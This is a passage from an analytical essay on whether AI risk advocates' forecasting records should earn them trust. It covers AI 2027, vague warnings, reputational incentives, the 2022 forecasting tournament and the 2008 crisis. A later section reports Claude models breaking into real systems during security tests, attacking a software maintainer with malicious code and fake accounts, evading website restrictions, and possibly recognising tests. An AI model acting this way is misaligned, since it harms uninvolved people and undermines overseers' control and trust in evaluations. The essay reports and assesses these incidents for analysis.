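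Mock's claim is hard to reconcile with the grades *AI 2027* received. Marcus's objection doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong. If anything, an accurate forecast of powerful AI is a better advertisement for it than a false one, and advocates who earn trust this way may also attract investors and generals. It is hard to say how much the advocates contributed to that interest, because the companies were making similar predictions with far larger budgets.

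Marcus has also made a testable claim. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that AGI timelines of two to three years failed "the sniff test", and listed weaknesses of language models, from chess to causal reasoning, that he thought nobody could fix completely in 24 to 36 months. That period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He also saw no evidence then that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work, a view that has held up poorly, at least in mathematics.

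### What remains open

In December 2026, the main forecast of *AI 2027* is still unresolved. The story's superintelligence is not due for another year, and its catastrophe is not due until 2030. So far, people have mostly graded the ordinary part of the story, in which AI gets better at programming and companies earn more money. Accuracy in that part is only weak evidence about the intelligence explosion that follows.

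A miss would now hurt the authors' credibility more than it would have in 2025. If they give a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%, the evidence would favour them by 12 to 1 if it arrived that year and the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1 if it didn't. Neither result would give much reason to trust them more or less than Mowshowitz, whose estimate is close to theirs. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much. If companies or governments slow it down in 2027, as the authors are urging them to, we might not learn that year who was right.

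## Vague and hedged warnings

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, which gives critics a date when they can declare its authors wrong. Many AI risk advocates avoid naming a date. They say that AI could soon become dangerous, that it will someday, or that nobody can know when. Critics can't easily refute such warnings, so advocates put less trust at risk by making them. Advocates also have less to gain, because a forecast that can't fail adds nothing to a record of accuracy.

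### One claim in four forms

Suppose an advocate believes that AI will become able to do all the work of AI researchers. The advocate could say so in any of these ways:

| Kind of statement | Example | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague forecast | "AI could soon do all the work of AI researchers." | No, because nobody knows what would count as a miss |
| Numerical hedge | "There is a 20% chance that AI will do all the work of AI researchers by the end of 2030." | Yes, in January 2031 |
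| Forecast with no date | "AI will one day do all the work of AI researchers." | Only if it comes true |
| Refusal to forecast | "Nobody can say when AI will do all the work of AI researchers." | No |

The 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 if AI can't do the work by then and 0.64 if it can (lower is better). The vague forecast sounds just as modest, but no outcome would count against it. Before the 20% forecast could be scored, the advocate would still have to say how to tell whether AI was doing "all the work".

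A forecast with no date can come true but can't fail, since there is always more time. A list of such forecasts can only collect hits, so a high success rate isn't evidence of accuracy. Someone who refuses to forecast can't be scored either, but "nobody can say" is still a claim about other forecasters, and anyone who kept getting the dates roughly right would refute it.

### "A serious possibility"

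In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This "somewhat jolted" the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean that an attack was much less likely. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

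No attack came. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04 and a forecast of 80% would have scored 0.64, so the same sentence was a good or bad forecast depending on which board member's estimate it stood for. If the attack had come, all of them could have said they had warned of it. Kent suspected that analysts choose such phrases partly for this reason, looking, knowingly or not, for wording that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

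Tetlock has made a similar complaint about pundits. When they say something "could" happen, they allow that it might not, so no outcome proves them wrong. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, borrow his description of forecasters as "reputation-protecting intuitive politicians". Listeners, by contrast, want to know whether a forecaster deserves a good reputation.

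"Could" is also ambiguous. Kent's colleagues sometimes used it for a chance and sometimes for an ability. For example, they wrote that "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar when they had no evidence that anyone was developing it. "AI could help terrorists make a virus" might likewise describe what a model is able to do or how likely an attack is, and testers can check only the model's ability now.

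Kent proposed tying a few words to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take 12. Analysts would keep "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and would never add an adjective to it. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and the CIA acknowledged in a later note on the essay that his efforts "did not prevail". Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

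Kent also noticed a difficulty that AI risk advocates with moderate estimates face. A 30% chance of something terrible is very important, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will make readers relax. An advocate who gives extinction a 10% chance could accurately call it "unlikely", but few people would act. Calling it "a serious possibility" might get people to act, but some of them would think the advocate meant 80%. Stating the estimate as a number avoids both false reassurance and exaggeration.

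### Why an expert might shade a report

It is tempting to put vague wording down to timidity. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that experts who simply want to look well informed have reason to hold back what they know, even when their listeners understand exactly what they are doing. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send. The model has four steps:

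1. An expert privately sees a sign of what will happen. Good experts see more reliable signs than poor ones, but at first the model assumes that experts don't know which kind they are.
2. The expert makes a report.
3. The listener later learns what happened, compares it with the report, and revises their opinion of the expert.
4. The expert foresees all this and makes whichever report will lead, on average, to the best opinion.

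Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of all experts are good and read the signs correctly 90% of the time. The other half do no better than a coin toss, so the average expert is right 70% of the time. Everyone thinks a disaster has a 10% chance. An expert now sees a sign that it is coming, which raises the chance to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%

The listener would certainly want to know this. If the expert had seen the opposite sign, the chance would be only about 5%.

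Suppose the listener takes reports at face value. If an expert's report matches what happens, the listener will think there is a 64% chance that the expert is good, and if it doesn't, a 17% chance. Even after the warning sign, the disaster is unlikely, so an expert who reports the sign will probably look wrong and can expect an average rating of 26%. An expert who hides the sign and says all is well can expect 54%, so the expert hides it.

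A listener who understands that experts give this reassurance whatever they have seen will ignore it and still think the chance is 10%, so the expert's information is lost. In this version of the model, honest reporting is possible only when the starting probability is between 1 − *r* and *r*, where *r* is how often the average expert is right. Here that range is 30% to 70%. Most people would put the chance of an AI catastrophe well below that.

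Giving an exact figure doesn't solve the problem. An expert who says "21%" has revealed the warning sign just as clearly, and will look worse if the disaster doesn't happen. A Brier score would reward the honest 21%, but this listener is trying to judge how good the expert's information is rather than score the forecast.

When signs can take many values instead of two, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is impossible except in special cases. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme report looks like it came from bad information. In one version of the model, experts still convey some information, but they say only whether a quantity will be higher or lower than expected. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) describes this as conveying the direction but not the intensity of what the expert knows.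 The warning "AI could soon be dangerous" is roughly similar, since people who hear it learn that they should worry more but not how much more. Listeners who hear only such messages are also slow to learn which experts are good.

In the model, experts can also have an incentive to exaggerate. This happens when they know how good they are and listeners expect them to state what they finally believe. Experts also shift their statements towards what their audience expects, so an advocate speaking to people who already think catastrophe is likely may look better informed by sounding more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

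In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had people play the game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. But they often misreported what they had seen even when honesty could have been the best strategy, so the pressure to distort reports may be stronger in practice than in theory.

### Numbers, words and blame

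Forecasters who want to be honest might still worry that people will hold a number against them. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested this in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018) by having 291 people read about a volcano. An expert said that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, gave a "20% likelihood" that it would, or used both expressions. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

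The expert lost credibility in every group, though nothing had shown the forecast to be wrong. The loss was greatest when the forecast said "unlikely" and smallest when it said "20% likelihood". Adding the number in brackets after the word didn't help much. In two further experiments about floods and forest fires, ranges such as 10–30% preserved credibility about as well as a single figure. The wording made no clear difference to whether people would evacuate and little difference to what they would pay for insurance, so it may affect a forecaster's reputation more than people's actions.

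Jenkins and colleagues recommend numbers for unlikely events wherever possible, but they studied only cases in which the event happened. Collins and Mandel also included cases in which it didn't, using a financial adviser's forecast of the chance that a share price would rise. In experiments with 258 and 601 people, the adviser who had given a number again fared better than the one who had said "unlikely" when an unlikely rise happened. When it didn't happen, the adviser who had said "unlikely" got more credit. For probable events, the wording made no difference.

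This changes the practical advice, because unlikely events usually don't happen. In the larger experiment, the number's advantage after a rise was 0.80 standard deviations, and the word's advantage after no rise was 0.46. If a calibrated adviser gives a rise a 25% chance, the average effect of using the number is about

0.25 × 0.80 − 0.75 × 0.46 ≈ −0.15

standard deviations. The adviser would do slightly better, on average, by saying "unlikely".

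Collins and Mandel's explanation is that people hear advice in a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like "don't buy", while "a 25% chance of rising" could be a reason to buy or not to. The adviser's credibility depended heavily on whether this implied advice had worked out. Once the researchers took that into account, the numerical accuracy of the forecast explained almost nothing more. However, their measure of the advice already included whether the forecast had come true, which somewhat biases the comparison against accuracy. Participants also translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, perhaps because some gave the chance that the event *wouldn't* happen.

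AI risk advocates usually call a catastrophe "a real danger" rather than "unlikely", and people hear that as advice to act. If the same explanation holds for phrases like this, then when a 10% risk doesn't materialize, as is usual, an advocate who used such a phrase will lose more trust than one who said "10%". Neither set of experiments tested this prediction.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants and found that people mostly didn't dislike uncertainty itself. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: people didn't like it when a confident-looking adviser added "probably".

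Later research measured whether people followed the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had 17,615 participants make forecasts for money, mostly about sport, and then showed them a prediction, usually from a statistical model. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in an American football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were at least slightly more likely to follow advice that came with a range, though the difference was not always significant. The difference didn't depend on whether people knew the adviser's track record.

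These results are fairly encouraging for advocates who state their uncertainty, although a range of football scores is easier to accept than a range of dates for the end of the world, and sports fans expect surprises. "I'm 80% sure it will come between 2028 and 2045" may well persuade more people than "2033", and certainly more than "I'm not sure".

### The one-sentence statement

In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, contains no date or probability.

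The sentence recommends a priority and doesn't predict anything. Read as a forecast, it is as vague as anything Kent complained about. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 90% could both sign it, just as the members of Kent's board all approved "a serious possibility". Leaving out the numbers presumably made it easier for many experts to sign, and any trust the sentence earned came from their names. Nobody can later count it as a correct forecast, or fairly call it a failed one because humans are still here.

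### Declining to give a date

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a much bolder claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is AI far more capable than people. They decline to predict a date in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website. They consider the outcome an "easy call" and the date a "hard call".

Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard had been the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but he couldn't have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They also cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where the community's predicted date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. They think nobody may know the date until it is too late to act.

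A person can be confident that something will happen without knowing when. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 92% chance that it will happen within 50 years. But the date is very uncertain, with a 10% chance that the event will happen within about two years and a 10% chance that it will take more than 45.

But anyone who knew that much could also say "5% this year" and build up a record. Szilard couldn't name the year of the first bomb, but he could have given odds that it would take less than a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares defend declining to give an exact date, but that is no reason to withhold probabilities. Metaculus's errors don't show that such probabilities are worthless either, because the errors were all in the same direction and a reader who noticed could have allowed for them.

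Yudkowsky has benefited before from giving a number. According to the website, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16% on much the same question, so the result favours his forecast over theirs by about 7 to 1. He would have earned none of that credit if he had only said the outcome was hard to predict.

If dangerous AI had no chance of arriving in the next 50 years, the world could wait before banning it. Somebody who wants a halt now must therefore think there is at least some chance that it will arrive much sooner, and could reasonably say what the minimum chance is. A government would need a rough figure anyway, because a danger that might arrive in two years calls for different measures from one that might arrive in thirty. Kent's readers asked "what are you paid for, anyway?" when analysts told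 them that something was impossible to estimate.

An advocate who gives no date may still seem to have given one and missed it, because a warning that something might happen "soon" can sound wrong after decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post that shares the book's title, recalls that Yudkowsky has been warning "for decades" that AI "might soon" exceed human abilities.

Russell's position that the case for concern "isn't about imminence" is easier to defend, because losing control of AI would be disastrous whenever it happened. According to Obsolete, other advocates also said imminence had never been essential to their argument. That is consistent with what many of them have written, but several have also published early dates. People who have used a short timeline to get attention can't expect audiences to forget it when it lengthens.

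### What an undated claim can earn

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is a conditional forecast. In principle, people could refute it by building a superhuman AI and surviving, but nobody could confirm it. Until then, because the forecast has no date, each year's events are equally likely whether it is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1), so they give a listener no reason to trust the forecasters more or less.

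The outcome also isn't obviously easy to predict. According to Lawfare, the argument depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Szilard was in a better position when he helped to warn the government in 1939, because physicists had already shown that splitting uranium atoms released the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. This confirmed an important part of his reasoning before anyone had built a bomb.

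People who warn about AI risk can earn credit in the same way if their argument implies something that researchers can check early. For example, someone who thinks that training will give AI hidden aims could say which signs of those aims should appear in current models, and how often. A correct prediction would count in their favor only if people who expect AI to be safe had predicted something different.

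## Whether accuracy about capabilities should carry over to risk

AI risk advocates warn about what AI will do to people, but most of their correct predictions are about its capabilities. Premise 4 is that credit for these predictions carries over to the warning. How much credit should carry over depends on how closely the predictions and the warning are connected.

### The steps from capability to catastrophe

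For the catastrophe that advocates fear, roughly four things have to happen:

1. Powerful AI arrives.
2. Its aims turn out to differ from what people intended.
3. Nobody corrects the fault in time.
4. A catastrophe follows.

The chance of catastrophe is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a listener gives the arrival of powerful AI a 30% chance, and the later steps 50%, 62.5% and 80%. The last three multiply to 25%, so the chance of catastrophe is 7.5%. If an advocate with a superb forecasting record then persuades the listener that powerful AI is 90% likely, the total rises to 22.5%. Even if the listener became certain that powerful AI was coming, the total would be only 25%.

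A listener who gives the last three steps a combined chance of only 1% would raise their estimate of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.9%. Both listeners have tripled their estimates, which could matter a lot to a government. But the second listener still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, and the advocate's record on capabilities gives no direct reason to think otherwise.

The steps are not completely separate, though. If AI improves quickly, people have less time to find and fix its faults. If the first listener raised the third probability from 62.5% to 87.5% for this reason, their total would be 31.5%. The way AI arrives could also lower the third probability. Someone who had feared a sudden leap by a secret project might be reassured by watching companies release slightly better models every few months.

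Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly makes three separate claims about the danger from the company's own models: the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities; severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed; and even if it had, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. A forecaster who correctly predicted that models would soon gain those covert abilities would undermine the first claim but not the other two.

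People who know a lot about AI capabilities also disagree about the later steps. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Reasons to extend some credit anyway

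A listener might still trust a good capability forecaster a little more on the later steps, because good forecasters split questions into parts, look for similar cases and change their minds when the evidence changes, and these habits are useful in almost any subject. However, the advocates made most of their successful forecasts by extending a trend, which they can't do for AI catastrophes because no such trend exists.

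Good judgement may carry over to risk even if a method doesn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* named Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety and possibly Peter Wildeford as having done especially well in two years of forecasting contests run by the blogger Scott Alexander. The reader noted that all three put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does, but conceded that three examples are very few, that these forecasters move in overlapping circles, and that people who already worry about AI are more likely to notice such a pattern.

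Another reason is that the later steps sound bizarre, as did the forecasts that came true. In 2015, for example, Matthews dismissed the advocates partly because their argument needed so many leaps of imagination. People who took a strange conclusion about scaling seriously may be better placed to judge one about extinction. But being open to strange ideas also makes it easier to believe false ones, so this openness is only worth trusting in someone who has also correctly rejected some strange ideas.

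### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for a connection between forecasting accuracy and views on risk. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers estimated the chances of disasters by 2100 and answered many shorter-term questions. The institute paid participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

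The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and a lesser catastrophe a 20% chance, while the median superforecaster gave them 1% and 9%. The two groups differed most over AI. Few people changed their minds, although they had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the question.

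By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
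| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer every time. If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. They probably weren't independent, since language models that improve faster than expected will do better on all four tests. If the results shared a single cause, the combined evidence is only about as strong as a single result, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

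The difference matters if the credit carries over to risk. Suppose a listener starts by trusting both groups equally and averages their estimates of the chance of extinction, which gives 3.5%. Favoring the experts 3 to 1 on extinction too would raise the average to about 4.8%, and favoring them 65 to 1 would raise it to 5.9%, almost the experts' own figure. If none of the credit carries over, the average stays at 3.5%.

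The other questions give a reason for caution. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They thought a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual 0.01 million. The experts on climate and on AI were mostly different people, but experts in both fields expected technology to advance faster than superforecasters did. That tendency made the experts' forecasts less accurate on climate technology and more accurate on AI, so their better results on AI may have had little to do with understanding it.

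### The missing correlation

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about AI. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates to believe.

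This looks bad for premise 4, but a real connection could easily have gone undetected. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and concern about AI is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. A score on 38 questions also contains a lot of luck. If skill explains only a quarter of the variation in scores, the correlation that researchers should expect to see is

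0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 participants, chance alone can shift the measured correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, so a real correlation of that size could easily show up as zero. The study would have been less likely to miss a very strong correlation.

The questions were also poorly suited to the purpose. Many were about topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, even though it would be no help in anticipating something unprecedented. The people most and least worried about AI also gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, so those answers could do little to show which side was right.

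The risk estimates are unreliable too. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the wording would affect tournament participants less, which seems likely, but nobody had tested it. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of each estimate may reflect a person's general outlook. The choice of participants could also have affected the results, since about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

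The result gives sceptics little support either, since it doesn't show that better forecasters dismiss the danger. Even a strong correlation would have shown only which view good forecasters hold, and they could be wrong about a kind of event they have never had to forecast.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) foresaw the difficulty before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they wrote that questions with quick answers are of debatable relevance to long-term risk, while the relevant ones may take decades to settle. Their remedies included choosing early signs that are each closely related to the long-term danger but not to one another, and asking skilled forecasters to predict other skilled forecasters' judgements. Organisers can score these predictions within days.

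In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This is some evidence for the sceptics, but people with conventional opinions may find it easier to guess what everyone else thinks. Conventional estimates of AI progress were also too low.

The next large set of forecasting questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. But this question too is about whether powerful AI arrives, not whether it causes harm.

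### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

If a good forecasting record makes someone's warnings more credible, a bad record should make them less credible. In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, applied this reasoning to Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

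Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights to build an AI that improves rapidly by rewriting its own code. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since been central to progress. Hanson made mistakes too. For example, he praised Cyc, a project to build intelligence from hand-written knowledge, which now looks like a dead end.

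The nanotechnology forecast is closest to today's warning, because it also predicted that a new technology would soon kill everyone by default. If an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable in days, nobody would have time to correct it, so an error in the basement forecast about how AI arrives also weakens the case for the third step. People who count Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast in his favour can't fairly leave these forecasts out.

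But Garfinkel said that he had "cherry-picked" failures and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later admitted that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

A rough calculation suggests that, with so few forecasts, adding or removing one can change whether the record favours Yudkowsky. If his guess about nanotechnology meant 70%, and a cautious chemist would have said 1%, the outcome favours the chemist by 3.3 to 1. The Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1, so a listener who counted both would still be about 2 to 1 in his favour. If the forecast about his own team is also counted, with the same weight as the one about nanotechnology, the balance becomes about 1.6 to 1 against him.

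Some readers objected that the two clear failures came from the same early period, and that Yudkowsky had disavowed his work from before 2003. One compared using them to digging up somebody's high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers start an organisation and spend years of their careers on such a belief. He's right, so the early forecasts should count, but surely for less than ones Yudkowsky made in his forties.

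The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected more broadly that people who develop new ideas are bound to get some things wrong, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that many people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought listeners should correct for this. They should still take his ideas seriously, Ngo thought, because Yudkowsky had persuaded many people to study AI risk long before it was fashionable.

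Ngo's distinction is useful because a person can be good at noticing dangers but bad at estimating how likely they are. Skill at noticing dangers matters most when choosing which arguments to read, but a listener judging the probability of extinction needs someone who estimates well. A handful of dramatic forecasts is too short a record for correcting an overconfident forecaster's figures.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the exact probability of AI killing everyone can matter enormously. If it is 99.99%, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction helps in only one future out of 10,000. At 50%, it helps in half of them. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and others in the discussion thought Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%. Even at 95%, preventing the pandemic would help in only one future out of 20, so a funder who adopted his estimate would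 choose very different projects from one who said 50%.

### Forecasting how AI will misbehave

Forecasts of misbehaviour bear more directly on the warning than forecasts of capability, because they concern whether AI's aims go wrong and whether people can correct them. If evidence from such forecasts persuaded the first listener to raise the chance of faulty aims from 50% to 80%, the product of the last three steps would rise from 25% to 40%. Forecasts about the arrival of AI could not raise the listener's estimate of the risk above 25%.

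Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet. A model that believed its instructions might have thought it was attacking only a practice target.

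That excuse is weaker for a test by the UK's AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one, according to AISI, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

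Advocates could reasonably say that they had expected something like this. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, for instance, described some models behaving treacherously in tests by 2025. But advocates have predicted several kinds of failure, and these incidents match some better than others. In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. A model that attacks a stranger to complete an exercise is alarming, but unlike the AI in the most frightening scenarios, it isn't secretly pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

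*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents resulted mainly from the misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then later retreated from that claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

The incidents also provide mixed evidence on whether people will correct such faults. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports but hadn't eliminated them. Its first search missed one of the four break-ins, which happened in January, and it didn't find that one until August. But AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they had improved or had become better at recognising a test.

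Anyone who wants credit for forecasting misbehaviour would have to say how often it will happen and in what circumstances, because the measured rates vary so widely that an advocate and a sceptic could each choose one and claim to have been right. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, or one in 47,000. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found only four incidents, or one in 120 million, though most of those models probably had no chance to attack anyone.

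How much a correct forecast helps an advocate also depends on what the opponent predicted. Suppose the advocate had given an 80% chance that an AI model would break into a real company's systems by the end of 2026. The incidents would favour the advocate by 8 to 1 over someone who had said 10%, but by only about 1.1 to 1 over an AI executive who had said 70% because new technology always has faults that engineers then fix. To gain much over the executive, the advocate would need to predict that the faults will persist after engineers try to fix them.

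Less dramatic misbehaviour is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude got around limits on real websites, for example by using link-shortening services to evade restrictions on a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact. People could see them as early signs of AI escaping control or as ordinary software faults, depending on what they already believe.

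An independent review supports some of the advocates' concern but doesn't confirm their conclusion. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low. They thought it probably was, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

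If limited ability is mainly what keeps the risk low, capability forecasts are more relevant to the warning than the simple list of steps suggests. They can help people judge how long they have to find out whether a more powerful model would have bad aims, though they can't show whether it would. METR examined a related danger in November, with access to much more of Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research.

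## What became of those who warned of the 2008 financial crisis

Premise 5 is that the trust people earn by being right lasts until they need it. The best-known AI forecasts are too recent to show much about this, but the 2008 financial crisis is old enough to help test it. Several people publicly warned of the crisis, and they have since had more than 15 years to use whatever trust they earned.

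AI risk advocates want governments and companies to act, and officials can easily ignore a famous person. So although some people who warned of the 2008 crisis became famous, better signs of their influence are the offices they later held, the rules governments adopted, and whether anyone took their later advice.

### Who saw it coming

In December 2008 Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said he didn't know anyone who had predicted the crisis. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, looked for people who had. To qualify, people had to have explained their reasoning, predicted a recession as well as a fall in house prices, made the prediction themselves in public, and given some idea of the timing. The twelve who qualified included two prominent American professors, Nouriel Roubini and Robert Shiller, as well as a stockbroker and a Danish graduate student.

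The condition about timing excluded Raghuram Rajan, who had given a warning in 2005 as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But the condition was loose. Bezemer's entry for the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer begins with a September 2001 prediction that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", and American house prices didn't start falling until 2006.

City A.M.'s *Ignore the cranks* objects to the claim that outsiders beat mainstream economists, arguing that when enough cranks make enough predictions, somebody is sure to be right. Bezemer had anticipated this objection and argued that lucky guessers should have little theory in common, whereas his twelve shared a concern with growing debt. That helps, but he looked for the shared theory only among people who had predicted the crisis. To test the theory, he would also have had to count the people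 who used it to predict crises that never came.

Bezemer also judged some of the twelve generously. Dean Baker, who co-directed a Washington think tank, forecast that the American economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007. It grew by 2%, and the recession began only that December, but Bezemer calls the forecast "only slightly premature". Steve Keen, an associate professor at the University of Western Sydney, predicted a recession in Australia. Writing in June 2009, Bezemer cited as support official forecasts that the Australian economy would shrink that year. It grew instead, and Australia was one of the few rich countries to escape a recession.

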